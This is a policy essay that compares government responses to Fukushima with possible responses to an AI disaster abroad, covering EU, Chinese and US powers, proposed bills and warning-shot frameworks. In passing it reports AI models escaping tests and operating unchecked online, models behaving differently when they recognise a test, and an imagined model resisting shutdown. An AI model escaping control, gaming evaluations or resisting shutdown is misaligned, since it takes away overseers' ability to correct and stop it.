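Most countries have no frontier developers, so they have no frontier models in development to pause. They could only restrict access to foreign models, and that would not work for models people have already downloaded.

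### What 19 months would mean in AI

Chinese builders took an average of six years to complete a reactor between 2012 and 2021, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026). The 19-month freeze lasted about 26% of that six-year build time. If a new generation of AI models takes six months, a proportional pause in AI would last about seven weeks. A 19-month pause would cover about three generations.

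The six months is an assumption, and nobody has an agreed definition of a generation. The results change in proportion.

| Assumed length of a generation | 26% of a generation | Generations in 19 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 weeks | 6.3 |
| 6 months | 7 weeks | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 14 weeks | 1.6 |
| 24 months | 28 weeks | 0.8 |

The nuclear figures affect the estimate less. The EIA also cites build times of five to seven years, which would change the seven-week estimate to between six and eight weeks. But China approved no new reactors for 47 months, much longer than the formal freeze. Using that period, the equivalent delay in AI is 17 weeks, while a pause of 47 months would span nearly eight generations of AI models.

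The share of a product generation that a delay takes up is a better guide than calendar time to how far it would set back a developer. But the time inspectors need is better measured in months, because they don't work faster when the product changes faster. China's nuclear inspections took nine months. If AI inspectors took that long, their detailed report could cover models that companies had already replaced.

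A review that started in March 2026 with the best AI models of the day would have been badly out of date by November. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. People could solve every environment, while frontier models scored below 1%. In November, on the standard test setup, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives these figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Astra also scored 100%, but on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so that result is not comparable with the others. One test can't show that dangerous abilities grew as quickly.

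A pause of about seven weeks may be long enough to be useful. Anthropic said that its six-week delay helped it move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. But Anthropic chose what to look for and its engineers already knew the systems, advantages that outside inspectors would not have at the start.

### The EU can withdraw a model but not stop its training abroad

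The EU has the clearest legal powers. The European Commission can now demand information, demand access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce the model's risks, and impose fines. Under Article 93 of the *EU AI Act*, it can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that ignores the request.

The European Commission is likely to use these powers slowly. It says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. It can then open a more formal dialogue before requesting any measures. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. This procedure suits a dispute with one company better than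 an emergency involving the whole industry.

The Commission's power to withdraw a model also applies only to the European market. It could withdraw an American model from European users while the developer trained the successor in the United States. China's 2011 freeze did the opposite, since it suspended approvals for new reactors but let existing ones keep running.

Inspectors are scarce too. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. China's nuclear regulator had about 1,000 people in 2011, and even that was thought too few. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That would make a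 review much more manageable, since there are far fewer such companies than there were nuclear plants in Europe.

It would be harder to review how other organisations use AI. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, until December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rules for AI built into regulated products have been postponed until August 2028. For now, the Act gives regulators little basis for checking whether, say, an electricity company could keep working if its AI failed.

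### China could stop registering new services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public an AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. Regulators can order it to suspend the service if it seriously breaks the rules or refuses to correct a violation.

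The government could therefore impose a freeze much like its 2011 freeze on approvals by registering no new services and leaving existing ones alone. But the measures don't apply to models that a company doesn't offer to the public. Developers could keep training new models and using them internally, whereas a nuclear company could not build a reactor without permission.

China's leaders might not feel limited to this system. In 2011 the State Council suspended reactor approvals at a single meeting, without waiting for a new law. It could presumably order the country's AI developers to stop training just as quickly.

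### The United States has no licences to suspend

After Fukushima, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could order improvements at every American plant because it licensed them all. No federal agency licenses AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests some models before release, but only by agreement with their developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements in May, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026).

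In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to create a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Companies can choose whether to take part, and the White House does not plan to publish the framework (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). That secrecy would prevent the public scrutiny that was one of the main strengths of the European stress tests.

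Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed that frontier developers should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and report to a committee of the board. The accord created no legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The outside audits could produce some of the same information as a nuclear peer review, but the accord gives no one the power to stop a model that fails.

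The federal government does have cruder tools, such as export controls, which it used in June to make Anthropic disable two models worldwide. LawAI, a legal research group, argued that the episode showed the need for a transparent and legally sound way to deal with dangerous models. Export controls can stop a model, but they don't provide inspectors or a procedure for deciding when it is safe to restore the model.

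California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier AI. After the Hugging Face attack, the three legislators behind those laws asked companies to agree among themselves to slow down, with independent checks, until safety research catches up (*Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement to pace frontier AI*, Senator Scott Wiener's office). The laws probably don't let a state order a slowdown, since the legislators asked for a voluntary one.

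### Bills before Congress

Members of the House of Representatives introduced several bills in the summer of 2026, but none appears to have become law. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes three of them.

| Bill | Main requirement | What it would add to a review |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers must manage and assess catastrophic risks, undergo audits and report incidents | Regular information about each company's safety work |
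| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers must report dangerous capabilities, breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days | Early warning |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down a model in an emergency | A way to turn off running models |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with four cosponsors from both parties. According to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, they took it from a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. LawAI called that draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it unchanged. LawAI wanted the draft to override fewer state laws and give the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

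Anthropic has circulated its own bill. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

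The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft would be a serious obstacle to a Fukushima-style review, because a government could hold back a particular model only after finding an urgent danger in it. The American task force recommended major changes in 2011 despite finding no imminent risk, and China suspended approvals before its inspectors had found anything wrong.

### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed broader powers at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls for a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators working inside each company. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states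 to build powerful AI first.

He also wants to prevent AI models from building their successors without human involvement. A company that develops a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

The proposed wait would probably delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by a few months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because each new generation of models has to wait in turn, but not much longer, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. This is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had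 earlier written could greatly reduce the risks.

Lifland's results are similar. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. But the two analyses aren't independent, because both use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. He stresses that his estimates are very uncertain, and he generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027.

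Amodei designed the waiting period to slow AI development at all times, but an agency with the power to extend it could also use it to impose a freeze after a disaster. Customers could keep using existing models while inspectors worked. Such a freeze would slow development more than a ban on pre-training alone, because developers could not use their newest model for research.

Amodei would let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and would not let companies escape liability for harm by complying with the federal law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports both positions but calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate a longer slowdown with China.

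### What would inspectors test?

A nuclear inspector can compare a seawall with the height of a possible flood, or a battery's life with the length of a blackout. AI has no agreed design basis, and people agree more about what to test than about what counts as passing. In June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The White House accord covers several of the same risks and adds chemical threats.

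For now, companies set their own limits. Wiener's office notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach what the company calls the "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI chose the threshold, measured the model and decided how to respond, whereas in nuclear power the regulator has final authority over all three.

Developers also disagree about what should happen when a model fails a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares plans that OpenAI and Anthropic published eight days apart. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's plan resembled aviation safety rules and let the government block or reverse one.

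Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, though he would still rather leave them to the government than to the companies. He prefers to limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Inspectors could measure computing power much more easily than safety, but limiting it would not help them determine whether an existing model was dangerous.

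The stress tests suggest a partial solution, because European engineers assumed that a plant had lost power, whatever the cause. AI inspectors could assume that a model had escaped its test environment, or that someone had removed its safeguards, and then measure what it could reach and how quickly staff could stop it. They would still struggle to judge how the model would behave in ordinary use, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

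OpenAI's models operated on the internet unchecked for four days during the Hugging Face incident, according to Lieu's office. OpenAI's new shutdown system takes less than a minute, but someone has to notice the problem first.

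## Should we expect a review, a halt or faster development after an AI disaster abroad?

After an AI disaster abroad, other governments would most likely order a review and briefly ban the model or the use that caused it, while companies kept training new models. A general halt is less likely, unless the disaster convinced leaders that the next one could kill them too. Faster development is quite likely, and governments can combine it with a review. China did something similar after Fukushima, when it suspended approvals of new reactors and then raised its official target for nuclear capacity.

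### The case for a review

Governments usually repair things they depend on instead of giving them up. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, assets lost more than $2 trillion in value. Governments rescued the banks, then tightened the rules. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, locking people's files and demanding payment. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, and its hospitals kept using networked computers.

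In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) studied both cases and concluded that a crisis speeds up the use of existing laws, institutions and procedures but rarely creates new ones. They hope an AI crisis will lead to binding international rules, and they want governments to draft treaties in advance so that these are ready. But their argument better supports expecting a more modest response, because the measures now ready for AI are mostly tests, requests for information and incident reports. WannaCry led to little international governance, which they attribute to the lack of any institution with the authority to act.

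The cost of a halt also makes a review more likely. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, much of which would sit idle during a long halt. But they also wrote in March 2026 that AI was still a small part of the world economy, and a government can more easily stop something its economy doesn't yet need. Greater dependence would make a halt more expensive but wouldn't rule it out, since in 2011 the countries that gave up nuclear power had relied on it slightly more, on average, than those that kept it.

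A review is easier to arrange. Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposes one in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*. A council would examine AI incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of Chinese models. It would look for the most dangerous plausible explanation of the evidence and decide what to do if that explanation were true. Easterly says this would need no new agency or law, so a president could set it up within days of a disaster. But the council's assessments would be classified, so they could do little to reassure the public. Critics distrusted the European stress tests even though the national reports were public.

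Governments can also finish a review and find that nobody wants to resume building. A 2025 article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, cites a statistical analysis that links the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. The article also says that countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before it. It warns that a large AI disaster could destroy public trust in the same way.

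These figures are a serious challenge to the forecast, but they probably overstate the effect of the accidents. American utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s because demand was growing more slowly and costs were rising. After Fukushima, construction starts outside China fell only from 4.5 to 3.3 a year. An AI disaster could still frighten customers, insurers and investors without any government ordering a halt. That would slow the industry, though a company with plenty of cash could keep training models.

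### The case for a halt

The AI researcher David Scott Krueger argues in *Warning Shots: A Theory* that past disasters are a poor guide because they rarely threatened the politicians who had to respond. Leaders could safely wait for a disaster and then act under public pressure. Krueger writes that a single AI incident could kill everyone, including leaders, and that if they understood this, they would take AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. He mainly argues that governments could act without a disaster, but his argument also implies that a disaster might cause a halt if it persuaded leaders that their own lives were at risk.

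He compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had exploded one. The comparison partly weakens his argument, because after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, failed to agree on terms, and built tens of thousands of warheads. Leaders who fear for their lives may stop, but they may also try to get ahead of whoever threatens them.

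Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said the head of one AI company had told him privately that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it "would get governments to regulate" (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). This is second-hand evidence from one unnamed person, who predicted regulation but not necessarily a halt.

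The response to Chernobyl also fits the prediction of regulation better. Within five months of the accident, governments agreed on two international conventions, one on giving early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other after them. Italy gave up nuclear power, but the Soviet Union restarted two of the other reactors at Chernobyl before the end of 1986, and the plant's last working reactor ran until 2000.

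The AI industry's proposals on slowing development are better evidence that a halt would follow, because nuclear companies asked for nothing similar in 2011. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a global agreement on how to slow AI development if necessary, according to Cilluffo's *Closing the frontier AI gap*. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. A government that ordered a halt after an AI disaster would therefore face less industry resistance than nuclear regulators would have faced in 2011.

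However, these people mostly asked for a slower pace that applied to everyone. The Center for AI Safety says a slowdown would have to be collective, and that companies and countries would need a way to verify each other's compliance. No such system exists, so a government would have to either build one during the emergency or stop its own companies and trust its rivals to do the same.

Amodei has said that much more significant action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this and argues that politicians may be unable to discuss pauses seriously until an incident makes the danger concrete. A disaster could provide the evidence Amodei wanted, though he still opposes a general pause in his more recent proposals.

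Few American politicians have committed themselves to a position on AI. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in AI development and told three company leaders to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Axios then asked nearly 20 possible candidates for president in 2028 about AI and got one direct answer, according to MINT Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026). The others can still support a halt after a disaster, but almost none of the possible candidates has prepared voters for one.

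### The case for faster development

A disaster can persuade people that they need more of the technology that caused it. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills a large share of the population. AI companies reply that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must quickly build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies could argue that a more intelligent model would have noticed.

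Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop frontier AI development, so they predict a reaction they would hate. They expect an early disaster to involve a fairly weak AI, since they believe nobody would survive a mistake with a much stronger one. The public might then blame a terrorist or a faulty product without connecting the disaster to the more powerful systems companies were building.

Official advice already points partly in this direction. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) responded to the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks by calling for investment in AI for disease surveillance, medical countermeasures and tracing the source of an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises at the research organisation RAND about a virus made with the help of AI. The proposals included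 better biological surveillance, more intelligence work and monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities. None of this requires faster training of frontier models, and the commission also wanted model testing and safeguards. A country can build better defences with existing models, although companies would argue that newer models would work better.

A government might also speed up AI development to catch a rival. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, Americans worried that the Soviets could put nuclear warheads in orbit. Within a year Congress had passed a law that put large sums into education, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. But Sputnik is a limited guide to how governments would respond to an AI disaster abroad, because Americans were reacting to a rival's success rather than its failure.

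The comparison works better than it first appears, because an AI failure can also demonstrate power. A reactor meltdown has no military value, but a model that escapes a test and breaks into a well-defended company has shown skills that intelligence agencies want. Their governments might also worry that a rival already has those skills. A disaster in which a product simply made deadly mistakes would reveal much less that other governments want.

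### A framework for warning shots

In August 2026 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, which gives eight criteria for predicting whether an AI incident will lead to effective action. The team is part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to work on superintelligence.

| Criterion | What it means |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening |
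| Timely | It happens while governments can still prevent something worse |
| Visceral | People notice it and feel its effects |
| Sudden | It happens quickly enough to create a shared moment |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their beliefs |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development |
| Response availability | A workable policy is ready and has influential supporters |

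The team graded several imagined events on the first seven criteria. It left out response availability because that depends more on politics and preparation than on the event. In its view, a pandemic caused with the help of AI would easily count as visceral, sudden and unexpected, but investigators might never prove that AI had played a part, just as they have still not established where COVID-19 came from. Yudkowsky and Soares note that even the possibility of a laboratory leak did not lead governments to stop the riskiest virus research, which was continuing "largely unfettered" in August 2025.

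When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had used its coding agent to do most of the work in several successful cyberattacks, it argued that the same abilities made its models crucial for defence. The MIRI team expects a similar argument to redirect much of the anger after a worse attack, though it thinks people might stop accepting the argument if the disruption lasted long enough. It concludes that there may never be a warning shot that governments respond to properly.

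The team counts an event as successful only if it leads to restraints that make AI much less likely to cause human extinction. A thorough review like the European stress tests might therefore count as a failure, even if it saved many lives. The framework can still help predict reactions, but its final judgment of whether an event succeeded reflects what the team wants governments to do.

The criteria also leave out who announces the event. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a blog post from August 2026, discusses why American politicians reacted to the Hugging Face break-in after ignoring similar or worse incidents. Between December 2025 and February 2026, for example, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced their own models' break-ins and stressed that they were serious, whereas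 much less well-known security companies published the details of the Mexican attack.

That explanation is plausible but hard to test with so few cases. Another difference, noted in the post, is that OpenAI's model had found a previously unknown software flaw. Governments may also have reacted because earlier incidents had made them uneasy. Whatever the reason, an incident can meet several of the criteria and still attract little attention, so a government might also do almost nothing.

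### Fukushima from Beijing, Washington and Brussels

Fukushima would have scored well on most of the MIRI team's criteria. The table gives rough grades on the seven that still matter after an event. These grades are easier to assign in hindsight.

| Criterion | Beijing | Washington | Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely | Pass: companies had yet to build most of the planned reactors | Uncertain: 104 reactors were already running | Uncertain: more than 130 reactors were already running |
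| Visceral, sudden and unexpected | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Attribution | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Backlash | Uncertain: 42% support for nuclear power, but no elections to lose | Weak: 52% support | Divided: strong in Germany and Italy, weaker in Britain |
| Response availability | Pass: advisers had already recommended slower growth and newer designs | Pass: the regulator could order upgrades | Divided: the Commission could organise a review but not close a reactor |

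Officials in Beijing, Washington and Brussels saw the same explosions on television, and nobody doubted that a nuclear plant had released the radiation. These shared facts can't explain why China froze approvals, the United States ordered portable pumps and the European Commission organised a peer review. Backlash and the available responses varied more, especially within Europe. A forecast about AI should therefore give more weight to politics and prepared policies than to how frightening the disaster is.

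Everyone agreed that the reactors at Fukushima had failed, but people could blame nuclear power in general, an old design, a careless company or an extraordinary wave. The British government chose a narrow explanation and changed little. After an AI disaster, officials could likewise blame the technology or just one company's version of it.

### One imagined disaster

Suppose electricity companies in South Korea are running the national grid with AI agents built on an American model. One winter, the agents misread a fault and shut down power stations across the country. Staff need six days to restore the supply, and 3,000 people die in unheated homes and hospitals without power. Electricity companies in Europe and the United States use the same model. For several weeks, investigators can't rule out a cyberattack.

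The disaster would be visceral and sudden. The MIRI team notes that the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack, which caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the United States, made a stronger impression than the 2015 attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. A six-day blackout would affect far more people than either. It might not be much of a surprise, because experts have warned for years about AI in critical infrastructure. Attribution would be uncertain at first, and the company that built the model would hold much of the evidence.

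The case for defensive AI would be weaker than after a cyberattack, because the software that failed was supposed to keep the grid running. Companies might still say that a newer model would have diagnosed the fault correctly. All three governments would find it easier to take the agents out of the control rooms and let people run the grid again, which would not require anyone to stop training models.

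The European Commission could use its AI Act powers against the developer. It could more easily check electricity companies once the Act's postponed rules on critical infrastructure applied. The likely result is a review of how European companies use such agents, with some agents out of service during the review.

The US government would have fewer suitable laws, but the developer would be American, so officials could press it directly. The developer would probably withdraw the agents before being ordered to, because its customers would be disconnecting them anyway. Congress would already have several bills to choose from. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow, and Congress would be more likely to pass a modest bill that already had supporters than to design a licensing system before public attention faded.

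Beijing could order inspections of its own grid and stop registering similar services. It could also present the blackout as an American failure and encourage other countries to buy Chinese models, which would be easier if Chinese electricity companies used different software. Even then, the government would probably inspect its grid, because the operators would have to show that the same thing could not happen to them.

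The forecast depends more on the kind of disaster than on the death toll. If terrorists had used AI to make a virus, governments would have a much stronger reason to fund defensive AI. If an unreleased model had escaped from a laboratory, caused the blackout and resisted attempts to shut it down, the danger would come from developing the model at all, and removing agents from control rooms would not solve the problem. That disaster would make the strongest case for stopping training.

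### How far does the comparison hold?

Fukushima is a single accident, and governments did not respond to it independently. Fourteen EU countries took part in the same stress tests, so counting them as 14 separate decisions to review and resume would exaggerate the evidence. About 30 countries had nuclear power, but only a few have companies that train frontier models, and most of those companies are American or Chinese. A halt to training would therefore depend mainly on two governments, and what most countries did in 2011 is weak evidence of what either would do.

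Several differences would push governments towards a stronger reaction than in 2011. Radiation from Fukushima caused no documented harm to residents, whereas an AI disaster might directly kill thousands of people. The same model might also be running in other countries, whose governments could easily stop it for a few days because switching a model back on is much easier than replacing a closed power station. If the harm crossed borders, a joint response would be more likely because more governments would have victims in their own countries. Officials would also struggle to defend the claim that such a disaster could not happen in their country if their own hospitals were using the same model.

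Other differences would weaken the reaction. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Investigators may take months to agree on the cause, whereas the cause of the meltdowns was broadly clear within days. AI can also help counter some of the dangers it creates, while building more reactors would not have protected anyone from a meltdown. Rivalry would make the United States and China reluctant to stop alone, and the *Just Security* article warns that a slowdown after an incident could let China overtake the United States.

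The effect of lacking a mature regulator is less clear. In 2011 most nuclear countries had inspectors who knew the plants and could order changes, so leaders had a credible alternative to closing them. Without a similar regulator for AI, a government might do very little because nobody was responsible for acting. It might instead use whatever crude powers it had, as the United States did with its export controls on Anthropic's models. Those controls lasted only two weeks, but they didn't follow a disaster in which people had died. After thousands of deaths, a government without trusted inspectors would find it much harder to explain why a model was safe to turn back on.

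The effect of frequent small incidents is also uncertain. Fukushima came 25 years after Chernobyl, while AI companies disclosed several escapes and break-ins in 2026 alone. People may get used to such news and find even a serious incident less surprising. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that disasters don't automatically win support for regulation. But Krueger thinks concern about AI has grown very quickly since the start of 2026, helped by incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. If he is right, the public would already have an explanation for a disaster, and politicians who wanted a halt would have less persuading to do.
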